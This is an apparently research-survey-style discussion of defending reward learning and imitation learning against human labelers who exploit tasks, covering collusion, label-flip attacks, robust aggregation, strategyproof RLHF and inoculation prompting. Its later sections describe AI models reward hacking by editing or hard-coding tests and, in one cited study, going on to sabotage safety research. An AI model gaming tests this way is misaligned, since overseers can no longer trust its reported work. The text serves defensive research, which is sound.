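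One remedy is to model each person's reliability as varying from item to item. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, this makes it much harder to separate people's errors from the right answers. The paper describes one method that avoids the problem by assuming such variation is only occasional.

### Three colluders against seven honest labelers

A few colluders can dominate the skill estimates because their errors aren't independent. Suppose ten people label each item A or B. Seven are honest, err independently and are right 70% of the time. The other three agree to give the same random answer for each item.

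A majority vote of all ten is right 74% of the time, compared with 87% for the honest seven alone. Because the three colluders vote as a bloc, they often decide the result. Each colluder therefore matches the majority 75% of the time, and each honest labeler only 67%, so the colluders get higher weights. After one round of reweighting they appear to be 83% accurate, and the honest labelers 63%. In the next round the colluders' answer wins on every item. They now appear to be always right, the honest labelers appear to be guessing, and the final answers are no better than a coin toss. (This version settles on one answer per item in each round instead of keeping probabilities.)

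A better starting guess wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the wrong solution fits the labels better than the right one. The wrong solution's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded labels, averages about −5.5 per item, compared with −6.7 for the correct solution. The model assumes independent errors, so it can fit the colluders' perfect agreement only by rating them as experts.

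Some methods look for groups of people whose answers are strongly correlated. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes one that sorts labelers into groups, then estimates a single collective answer for each group. In the example, the three colluders would count as one person who guesses. But honest people who had the same training may also answer alike, and the method would merge them too.

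*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated this kind of collusion by adding colluders to real datasets until half of the labels came from them. A vote that corrects for which workers label which tasks was more robust than a simple majority vote, and its advantage was clearer against colluders than against ordinary spammers. The simulated colluders labeled every task, which probably made them easier to discount.

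Exploiters can look like colluders without ever having met, because they often use the same trick.

### Reliability scores for preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to the comparisons used to train chatbots. The data were 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, who could prefer either answer or call it a tie. For each person, the model estimates the probability of each of these three judgments given each possible true preference. The person's reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of a correct judgment, so pure guessing would score 0.33. The mean score was 0.65. Most of the people who scored below 0.4 had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a low score is weak evidence of dishonesty.

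The researchers then trained on the estimated preferences, giving more weight to comparisons where reliable people agreed. With direct preference optimization, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of their other results showed gains, though many were small.

The method also discards comparisons it estimates to be ties, and the share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29%. This could help against exploiters, because if honest labelers can't see what is wrong with an edited test and call the comparison a tie, discarding it also removes the exploiters' votes.

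But Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, which they estimate from the labels themselves. If most labelers prefer the edited test because it looks tidier, the method will probably treat that as the true preference. The few who noticed the cheat would then appear unreliable, and their labels would get less weight, perhaps on other comparisons too.

### From labels to actions

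Demonstrations raise an extra difficulty, because people seldom face exactly the same situation and several actions may be right. In 2022, Beliaev and colleagues adapted annotator models to this case with a method called ILEED. It gives each demonstrator i an expertise level ρ_i(s) between 0 and 1 in each state s, and assumes that the demonstrator acts according to

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) · π_ideal(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / n

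where π_ideal is the policy of a perfect demonstrator and n is the number of possible actions. In words, people follow the ideal policy to the extent that they are skilled, and otherwise act at random. With ten actions and an expertise of one third, someone takes the ideal action 40% of the time and each of the others 6.7% of the time.

Expertise can vary between states because the method represents each person as a list of skills, ω_i, and each state as a list of the skills it needs, f(s). To calculate person i's expertise in state s, it multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and applies the logistic function, so ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i). Training learns both lists and the ideal policy together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise level is 1, the method reduces to ordinary behavior cloning.

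ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and improved the final reward by an average of 7%. The largest gains came with simulated demonstrators. In one grid world with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. Cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91, where a perfect score is about 1. Random actions rarely agree with each other, so the nine incompetent demonstrators produced no competing pattern to learn.

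With demonstrations from six human robot operators of varying skill, the method's success rate averaged 66% over different subsets of the data, compared with 62% for a strong version of cloning. The two did equally well with all the data. The researchers also sorted chess players into five groups by rating, and the method, which wasn't given the ratings, estimated higher expertise for each higher-rated group. So it can detect real differences in skill. But it models bad behavior only as randomness, and Beliaev and colleagues suggest studying other kinds of bad behavior in future work.

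*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a more recent method for learning from mixed demonstrators, also describes each person's expertise with a single number, which cannot represent someone who is highly skilled at the wrong thing. Its tests include groups whose true expertise levels range from 0.1 to 0.9 and groups in which everyone is between 0.05 and 0.15.

### When exploiters look like experts

We can use the ILEED formula to work out what would happen with exploiters in the data, but this is an argument, not an experimental result.

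Suppose there are ten possible actions, including one right action and one exploit. Ordinary people supply 70% of the data. They choose the right action 40% of the time and spread the remaining 60% evenly over the other nine, or about 6.7% each. Exploiters supply the other 30% and always choose the exploit. A model that imitates this data perfectly uses the exploit about 35% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.067) and takes the right action 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4).

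Now compare two possible ideal policies under ILEED, choosing the expertise levels that make each fit best.

- If the right action is ideal, ordinary people have an expertise of one third, which describes them exactly. Their average log-likelihood per action is −1.99. Exploiters never take the right action, so their expertise is 0, and their log-likelihood is ln(1/10), or −2.30. The weighted average is −2.08.
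- If the exploit is ideal, exploiters have an expertise of 1 and a log-likelihood of 0. Ordinary people choose the exploit less often than chance, so the best the model can do is give them an expertise of 0 and a log-likelihood of −2.30. The weighted average is −1.61.

The second policy fits better than the first, and no mixture of the two actions improves on it. ILEED would estimate that the exploiters are the experts and that everyone else is acting at random. It would then learn to use the exploit every time, which makes it much less safe here than plain cloning.

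Most exploiting minorities are probably smaller than 30%. The table shows the ideal policy that fits best at several sizes.

| Exploiters' share of the data | How often a perfect copy uses the exploit | How often ILEED's ideal policy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 0% |
| 5% | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 16% | 33% |
| 30% | 35% | 100% |

With a 2% minority, ILEED treats the exploiters as noise, as its designers intended. The ideal policy begins to include the exploit once exploiters supply between 3% and 4% of the data, and consists entirely of the exploit at a little more than 20%. Between those points the right action is still the most common one, so a low sampling temperature would suppress the exploit.

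More competent ordinary demonstrators would reduce the exploiters' influence, but not enough to screen them out. If ordinary demonstrators chose the right action 90% of the time, a 30% minority of exploiters would no longer dominate the policy. The ideal policy would still use the exploit about a third of the time, roughly as often as a policy that copied the demonstrators perfectly.

### Copying what people meant to do

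Another approach is to correct each action instead of rating each person. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all the demonstrations express one underlying intention, which human error has obscured. Their method, Counter-BC, lets training replace a recorded action with any other action within a distance Δ of it. For each recorded pair of a state s and an action a, the loss is

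−Σ π̂(a′ | s) ln π(a′ | s), summed over the actions a′ within Δ of a

where π̂ is the policy's own distribution, rescaled to sum to one over those nearby actions. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks one action somewhere in that range. If several people aim at a puck and miss slightly in different directions, the policy can settle on a consistent shot that none of them made.

In a test by Sagheb and Losey, 20 people each steered a robot arm for two minutes of air hockey. A robot trained on their combined data hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with ordinary behavior cloning or two other methods. One of those two was a version of ILEED that was at a disadvantage because it had no information about who had supplied which data.

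However, exploits are deliberate, as when a programmer chooses to open the test file instead of the buggy one. If Δ is too small to connect those two actions, Counter-BC treats the choice between them as ordinary cloning would and keeps the exploit at its original rate. If Δ is large enough to include both, the loss is equally low for a policy that always opens the buggy file and one that always opens the test file. The assumption of a single intention is reasonable for 20 people trying to hit a puck, but exploiters have a different intention from everyone else.

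### Using trusted demonstrations

A developer with some demonstrations from people known to be honest can break the tie between the two patterns, but the result depends on how training uses those demonstrations. In the ten-action example with 30% exploiters, suppose the developer adds trusted demonstrations equal to 1% of the data, all showing the right action, and fixes the trusted people's expertise at 1. The best-fitting ideal policy still uses the exploit about 97% of the time, because it can accommodate the few added examples with little loss of fit.

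A better approach is to learn the ideal policy from the trusted demonstrations first, then estimate everyone else's expertise against it. The exploiters then get an expertise of 0 and ordinary people get one third. Sagheb and Losey mention several existing methods that similarly use a small graded set to judge a larger ungraded one. For labels, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* reports that a few known answers can also improve estimates of error rates.

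The trusted examples have to include tasks where cheating is possible, such as by editing a test, because an exploiter who is good at ordinary work will match the trusted people on all other tasks.

### Separating skill from intent

The ILEED model could also include a second goal:

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i · π_1(a | s) + λ_i · π_2(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i − λ_i) / n

Here ρ_i measures how closely person i follows the first goal, and λ_i measures how closely they follow the second. In the example, these two parameters describe both groups perfectly. Ordinary people follow the first goal with a strength of one third, exploiters follow the second completely, and the average log-likelihood rises to −1.39.

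The data still don't determine which goal is the honest one, because swapping π_1 and π_2 fits them equally well. The two camps of labelers posed the same problem, but here a single trusted demonstration of the right action is enough to resolve it, because it only has to identify which of the two patterns is honest rather than outweigh the exploiters' data.

Real data would contain more than two patterns, because honest programmers have different styles and some exploiters repair most bugs properly. A model that allows enough separate goals might assign one to a single unusual but honest programmer, and someone would then have to inspect and approve that goal.

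### Asking the model to act like someone honest

A simpler option is to include each person's identity in the training data, so the policy learns to predict what each one would do. The developer then asks it to act like someone honest. In the ten-action example, the policy would always use the exploit when acting like an exploiter, but only 6.7% of the time when acting like an ordinary person.

A low temperature is then much safer. At a temperature of 0.5, a policy that imitates the pooled data uses the exploit 56% of the time, because the exploit is already the most common action in that data. A policy that imitates only the ordinary people uses it 2% of the time and takes the right action 80% of the time.

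ILEED is the closest published method, although it uses demonstrators' identities only to estimate their skill. Beliaev and colleagues tested how much the identities contribute, using three simulated demonstrators who were each good at a different task. The policy scored 0.70 with identities and 0.10 without them, no better than behavioral cloning.

The developer still needs to know at least one honest person, and the records must show who did what. Huang and colleagues point out that many public preference datasets omit the labelers' identities. For one of their two datasets, they had to use each label's position in the record instead. Traded accounts are another problem because one account may contain the work of both honest people and exploiters.

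Identity labels can help in situations that mostly exploiters reach. In the earlier example, where 200 of 300 programmers changed a test's expected answer, a policy asked to act like the other 100 would leave the answer unchanged. If only exploiters had reached that situation, the policy would have to guess from how honest programmers behaved in other situations.

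## Can robust aggregation cap a minority's influence without silencing honest dissent?

Robust aggregation can cap a minority's influence on a learned reward, but the cap also applies to honest dissenters. A rule that uses only people's judgments can't separate a cheat from someone with unusual needs, because both look like outliers. The evidence consists of proofs, calculations, and experiments with simulated labelers or deliberately altered labels. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on a group that included both known cheats and honest dissenters.

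### Averages and medians

Suppose a developer estimates a separate reward for each of 20 labelers. For 19 of them, the exploit is worth −1 compared with honest work, and for the last it is worth +30. The average is (−19 + 30)/20, or +0.55, so one labeler has turned rejection into approval. The median, the middle value when the rewards are put in order, is still −1.

With the penalty strength β at 0.1, training on the average would raise an exploit from 1% of answers to about 71%, while training on the median would divide its odds by about 22,000. The median would stay at −1 even if nine of the 20 labelers reported +30 or +3,000. As long as most labelers are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest labelers' values.

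The usual pooled reward model already limits the effect of exaggeration, because it uses people's choices and not the strength of their feelings. If 19 labelers with a reward gap of −1 each choose the exploit 27% of the time and a twentieth always chooses it, the exploit wins 31% of the pooled comparisons and the fitted gap is −0.82. Averaging becomes a problem when a developer tries to account for how much people care by estimating each person's reward separately and maximizing the total.

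### Why a labeler might lie

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labelers who want to influence the final policy. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do.

One of their examples has two labelers and two possible answers. Suppose the answers are bug fixes. The first labeler cares only about speed, and the second cares only about readability. Fix A scores 0.5 on both. Fix B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on readability. If both labelers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method picks A. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike readability as much as they like speed, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first labeler's own reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

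A single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In another example, everyone else mildly prefers one answer, while the liar claims the strongest possible preference for a feature that nobody, including the liar, cares about. That claim outweighs all the others combined, so the winning answer is slightly better for the liar and worthless to everyone else. The example depends on the honest labelers' preferences being weak, like those of the 19 labelers at −1.

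Removing the incentive to lie can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any fully strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit to labelers, or 1% with 100 labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. With three or more possible winners, a voting rule that never rewards lying must always follow the same voter. If that voter's favorite answer is useless to the other 99, and all 100 like another answer almost as much as their own favorites, following the one voter loses nearly all the possible benefit.

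### Taking the median of people's preferences

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It works like this:

1. Describe each answer by a list of features, and estimate how much each labeler values each feature from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across labelers.
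4. Choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians that the plausible ranges allow.

Suppose the policy can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the median's direction, so only the median's sign matters. If the median for speed is negative, a labeler who likes speed can't change that by claiming to like it more, because their report is already positive. Claiming to dislike it could only make things worse. With limited data, estimation errors can flip a sign, so a small incentive to lie remains.

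The method requires knowing who made each judgment. It also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the policy can adjust those features independently, and that every labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies. The last two assumptions seem doubtful for language models, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. With d features, k labelers and n comparisons per labeler, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

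√(d/k) + k √(d/n)

ignoring constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. With 10 features and 100 labelers, the first term is about 0.3. Each labeler would have to make about a million comparisons before the second term was as small. This is an upper limit and the real loss could be much lower, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure it.

Still, a median can help where pooling does badly. In the earlier example, 5% of labelers always prefer an edited test and the rest guess. If each labeler judges 100 pairs, the honest labelers' estimated reward gaps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The exploiters raise the median to only about 0.013, compared with 0.10 for the pooled reward. With β at 0.02, an exploit that starts at 1% of answers rises to about 2% under the median, compared with 60% under the pooled reward. But the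 median also favors the edited test if most labelers mildly prefer it because it looks tidier.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two other strategyproof rules, also assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face. People say which option they prefer but not how strongly, so they can't exaggerate. The other follows the preferences of a labeler chosen at random. If 5% of labelers want the exploit and everyone else rejects it, the random rule selects it 5% of the time.

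### Defenses that don't need to know who labeled what

Many datasets don't record who made each judgment, so some methods look for bad labels instead of bad people. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gave each comparison its own error term δ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ)

Here A is the answer the labeler chose. A large error term δ lets training fit a surprising choice without changing the rewards. To keep training from fitting every choice this way, the method, R³M, adds a penalty of λ times the size of each error term, where λ is between 0 and 1.

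The best value of the error term δ is zero unless the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below 1 − λ. In ordinary training, a label that the model gives probability p influences the rewards with strength 1 − p. The error term caps that strength at λ. With λ at 0.5, a label with a probability near zero has about half its usual influence.

R³M weakens exploiters if most people reject the exploit. When 95% of labels reject it, R³M moves its reward gap from −2.9 to −3.6. But the method strengthens whichever side has more labels. If the honest labelers guess and the exploit wins 52.5% of comparisons, R³M treats the labels against the exploit as the surprising ones, and the gap in the exploit's favor grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

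Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards can be about as accurate as with clean data, provided the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Exploiters who supply a steady 2% of the labels violate that condition. The proof also sets the penalty so high that every error term is zero. This makes the method identical to ordinary training, so the theorem doesn't show that the error terms help.

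The experiments are better evidence that they do. In one test with a simulated robot, where the clearest quarter of the labels were reversed, R³M reached 21% of the performance achieved by training on the true reward, compared with 9% for ordinary training. Another experiment applied the idea to direct preference optimization with Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model, using existing human preference data with no added errors. An AI judge preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's in 64.1% of dialogues, compared with 59.9% for the standard method.

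R³M gave an error term to 1.2% of the comparisons in the dialogue data and 10.8% of those in a set of summaries. The AI judge, Claude 3, disagreed with the labels on these comparisons more often than with the rest. Some of these labels were probably mistakes, but others may have come from people with unusual tastes.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* prepares for the worst case instead of trying to identify bad labels. For a simple kind of policy, reversing a label changes each training step by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers are. A developer can therefore calculate in advance which labels would do the most damage if they were false. The method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, while a softer version gives them less weight.

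The researchers prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can drift from one trained on clean data, no matter which K labels an attacker reverses. The proof rests on three assumptions: the log-probability of each answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalizing constant; training stays near its starting point; and the developer knows an upper limit on the number of false labels.

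They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit after reversing 30% of the labels, which they describe as a stress test. The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and one trained on the original labels, so lower is better. The random-error correction assumes every label had the same 30% chance of being reversed. The extra penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point.

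| | Random labels reversed | Labels with the largest effects reversed | Labels chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Random-error correction | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Extra penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The random-error correction was the best defense against random errors and the worst against targeted ones. It undoes the pull toward 50% that random errors cause. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, a true win rate of 70% is recorded as 58%, and the correction restores it to 70%. But if exploiters have raised an edited test's win rate to 52.5%, the same correction raises it further, to 56%.

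Trim-K alone failed against the targeted attack because it removed only 42% of the reversed labels, and it also discarded good data. Even with the extra penalty, it did slightly worse against that attack than a method designed for differences between training data and later use, which scored 0.103. Developers should therefore choose different defenses depending on whether they expect careless labelers or saboteurs. Trim-K also seems poorly suited to exploits, because it ignores which answer won. If it removes a comparison between an edited test and a real fix, it does so whether the labeler was an exploiter or an honest person who caught the edit.

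### When most of the data may be bad

All of these methods need honest data to outweigh dishonest data somewhere. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why only outside information can replace that assumption. Suppose half the data is real and the other half is an exact but shifted copy. Both halves are equally consistent, so no calculation can show which is real. Annotator models likewise can't identify which of two opposing camps of labelers is right.

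If only a quarter of the data is real, the rest could form three more groups, each as large and consistent as the real one. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) uses this kind of example to explain why a single estimate becomes impossible. A method can at best return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues prove that this is often possible, even when an adversary controls most of the data. False data that resembles the real data can't move the answer far, and false data that differs a lot forms a separate group.

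A small amount of trusted data can then be used to choose among the candidate answers. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted examples needed to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds only a few. If one candidate reward scores edited tests higher and another scores real fixes higher, a few carefully checked comparisons of edited tests with real fixes should be enough to choose between them.

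This limit matters even when exploiters are a tiny part of the workforce, because they may still supply most of the judgments on the exploit.

### When the outlier is honest

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where following the majority does harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students may miss the information they need to afford college.

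The opening numbers also fit this case, where information about the grant is a nuisance worth −1 to 19 students but is worth +30 to the twentieth. The average, +0.55, gives the better answer here, because the median, −1, ignores the student with the most at stake. A rule that receives only these 20 numbers has to treat the student and the exploiter the same way.

Comparisons often don't even show how much each person benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If people reliably choose what is better for them, they make the same choices whether the grant information is worth +30 or +2 to the twentieth student, although the average benefit is +0.55 in the first case and −0.85 in the second. Kleine Buening and colleagues can estimate strength of preference because they assume that people with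 weaker preferences choose less consistently. But under that assumption, someone with a preference of +30 would choose the other answer only about once in ten trillion comparisons, so no real dataset could distinguish +30 from +10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to learn a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, answer A has an average reward μ_A and a spread σ_A, and

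P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. In the other version, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as a labeler's income, affects people's judgments.

They tested this on the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels as their pooled reward model. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in reward for the mixture, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of judgment separately. The method detected the disagreement without knowing which instructions a labeler had followed.

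The researchers then scored each answer cautiously, using a reward that the model gave the answer only a 1% chance of falling below. With the fixed-levels version, this cut the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary pooled reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

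Cautious scoring would probably help the low-income student, since leaving out the grant could be very bad for someone. It could also suppress an edited test that only a few labelers notice and condemn. But saboteurs could also veto an honest answer by condemning it, and in principle they would need to be only a little over 1% of labelers. The spread alone can't distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine the answers with the most disagreement, and they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

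### Protecting the worst-off, or choosing a jury

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, makes the worst-off labeler or group as well off as possible, so it would favor the student who needs the grant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can manipulate this method by pretending to be worse off. In the earlier example, the second labeler might instead value speed and readability equally. Fix A is then worth 0.5 to each labeler, and fix B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second, so the method picks A. If the first labeler again pretends to dislike readability, A appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method switches to B. When the rule protects individuals, one convincing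 liar can change the result this way, however many honest labelers there are. When it protects groups that it infers from the data, a consistent set of exploiters might qualify as a group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a compromise that maximizes total benefit while limiting how much any person or group can lose. They illustrate such rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. A looser limit gives each person, including a liar, less power to block a decision, but it also protects honest minorities less.

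A developer could also choose a representative jury and let it decide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", whose authority comes from representing the public. If exploiters make up 5% of the population, a random jury of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one, but almost no chance of having an exploiting majority. But if low-income students make up 20% of the population, they have only a 0.4% chance of forming a majority. To protect them, the developer would have to reserve enough seats for them on questions of financial aid or require more than a simple majority. Someone would then have to decide which groups have a special stake in which questions, and check that jurors belong to the groups they claim.

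### How to tell a cheat from a dissenter

*Three Models* argues that whether disagreement counts as an error depends on the labeler's role. Some labelers stand in for the designers, who can overrule them. Others provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true. Checking agreement between labelers makes sense for both roles, and checking labelers against the designers' known answers suits the first especially well. But when labelers represent the public's preferences, disagreement is expected and doesn't indicate poor work. The paper recommends splitting a judgment into parts and treating each part according to the role labelers play in it.

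A developer could ask labelers separately whether a repair fixes the bug and which repair they prefer. An exploiter who calls an edited test a real fix is then making a factual error, unlike a student who is only expressing a preference for reading about grants.

Checks with **known answers** work best for questions of fact. Suppose a developer hides ten comparisons between an edited test and a real fix among a labeler's ordinary tasks. Exploiters, who are 2% of labelers, choose the edited test every time, and everyone else chooses it 55% of the time because it looks tidier. Someone who chooses it all ten times has about an 89% chance of being an exploiter. These checks only catch exploits the developer already knows about, and an exploiter who recognizes them can pass.

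Checking whether people answer consistently mostly identifies careless people. Someone who guesses will often change their answer when a question is repeated, while exploiters and sincere dissenters should both give the same answer again. Related questions might separate exploiters from dissenters. A student who needs financial aid would probably also want to know about fee waivers and scholarships. An exploiter might stop preferring edited tests if those tests no longer earned credit.

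Dissenters' **stated reasons**, such as "I can't afford college without this," can show a developer what the majority has missed. But reasons are easy to invent or paste from a chatbot, and even honest people give unreliable ones. When Wu switched labelers' choices in 2026, most labelers then explained a choice they hadn't made.

Outcomes are the hardest evidence to fake. Held-out tests can show whether a repair works, and a company could check whether students who learned about the grant went on to receive it. An exploit should fail such a check because, by definition, it defeats the purpose of the task. Outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so it makes sense to start with the answers labelers disagree on most. That would miss an exploit that nearly all labelers approve of, so the developer also needs to check some answers at random.

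No outcome would settle some disagreements, such as whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle. Liu and colleagues ask whether the goal here should be an average, a robust aggregate, or a separate reward for each group or person. Separate rewards would let the low-income student read about grants without bothering anyone else. They would also give gameable users the harmful answers they reward, and give exploiters edited tests that other people then have to rely on.

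## What can training do when some exploits stay in the data?

The safest remedy is to stop rewarding the exploit, because reinforcement learning then suppresses it even if the model has already copied it from people. But the developer has to know how the exploit works or detect it during training. Other methods change what the model learns from exploits. The best known, inoculation prompting, works fairly well in fine-tuning but unreliably in reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from exploits that AI models or scripts produced. Two tests used human writing, but neither involved people cheating at a task.

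### Asking for the exploit

Inoculation prompting ties a bad behavior to an instruction that the model will rarely see in use. In the bug-fixing example, a developer would take these steps:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the exploit, such as "Make the test pass, even if you have to change its expected answer."
2. Add it to the prompt of every training example, honest or not.
3. Fine-tune the model on the recorded answers as usual.
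4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that it works by making the exploit less surprising to the model. When a policy chooses among a few actions, behavior cloning pushes it toward the recorded action with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy already gives that action. If a model edits tests 1% of the time without being told to and 90% of the time when told to, the instruction reduces the push toward editing tests from 0.99 to 0.10.

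The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offers a rough formula for the change in the exploit rate when the instruction is absent:

change = k × (rate in the data − original model's rate with the instruction)

Here k measures how well learning carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. In a small test with traits such as playfulness, k was close to 1. If every example is an exploit and the instruction already elicits the exploit 90% of the time, the formula predicts a rise of about 10 percentage points, compared with 99 for ordinary training.

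If only 2% of the examples are exploits, the same instruction mostly precedes honest answers, so training would teach the model to ignore it. That should not make the model cheat, but it could weaken the model's ability to follow instructions. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated models on clean data, they found no significant loss of task performance, but instruction following got worse in one of the two models they checked.

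The researchers' main coding test used Python answers that simply returned the value expected by the one visible test. When all the training answers were exploits, two of four inoculation prompts still produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training. When half were exploits, all four did. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse, so the benefit depended on what the prompt said. The researchers did not test training data in which only a small minority of answers were exploits.

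One of their experiments used 24,000 human replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic, then trained a model to write such replies after an instruction to be mean or harassing. Four of the five instructions reduced the model's toxicity in ordinary use more than asking for politeness after training did. These replies are the closest this research comes to data from hostile demonstrators, but because of the filtering, they made up the whole dataset instead of a minority of it. The other experiment with human writing used restaurant reviews, which the researchers selected so that every review mentioning ambiance had a high rating. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the model lost by learning this false pattern.

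A developer who knows which examples are bad can add the instruction to only those examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French.

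### Why the wording matters

Adding an instruction to training data suppresses only the behavior that the instruction describes. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data containing insecure code or exploits, the models misbehaved much less on unrelated subjects but still produced the insecure code and the exploits.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can also matter. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend trying several instructions on the original model and choosing the one that elicits the most bad behavior. In four of five settings, the amount of bad behavior an instruction elicited correlated with its later success (0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, the original model had not been trained to follow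 instructions, so none of the instructions elicited the exploit.

Realistic exploits are harder to describe. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (Jose, 2026), the training answers looked like lazy but plausible attempts, with extra code to make particular tests pass. Instructions to "reward hack" or hard-code the tests had little effect on the wider misbehavior that followed. Only a long prompt adapted from the one that generated the dataset prevented it. Jose did not check whether this prompt also reduced what the models learned in general. Human exploits are not generated from a prompt, so a developer would have to study the tricks and write one.

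Inoculation can also suppress behavior the developer wants. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes part of the effect to the mismatch between prompts in training and in use, which can weaken everything the model learned. Varying the wording of the instruction restored the wanted behavior but also some of the unwanted behavior. Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction, and Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens even when the prompt means the opposite.

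In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of removable weights. They train one adapter on the bad behavior and freeze it. They then train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is attached, and discard the first afterward. This could help with exploits that no instruction reliably elicits, but the developer needs enough examples of the exploit to train the first adapter.

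### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation to limit the wider effects of cheating rather than the cheating itself. Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, under a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) that presented exploits as acceptable. The models still learned to exploit the tests, but unlike models trained without this prompt, they did not go on to sabotage safety research or reason about harmful goals. Of the remedies the team tried, this one prevented the wider misbehavior most reliably. By Jose's account, forbidding exploits delayed the cheating but made the models misbehave more widely afterwards.

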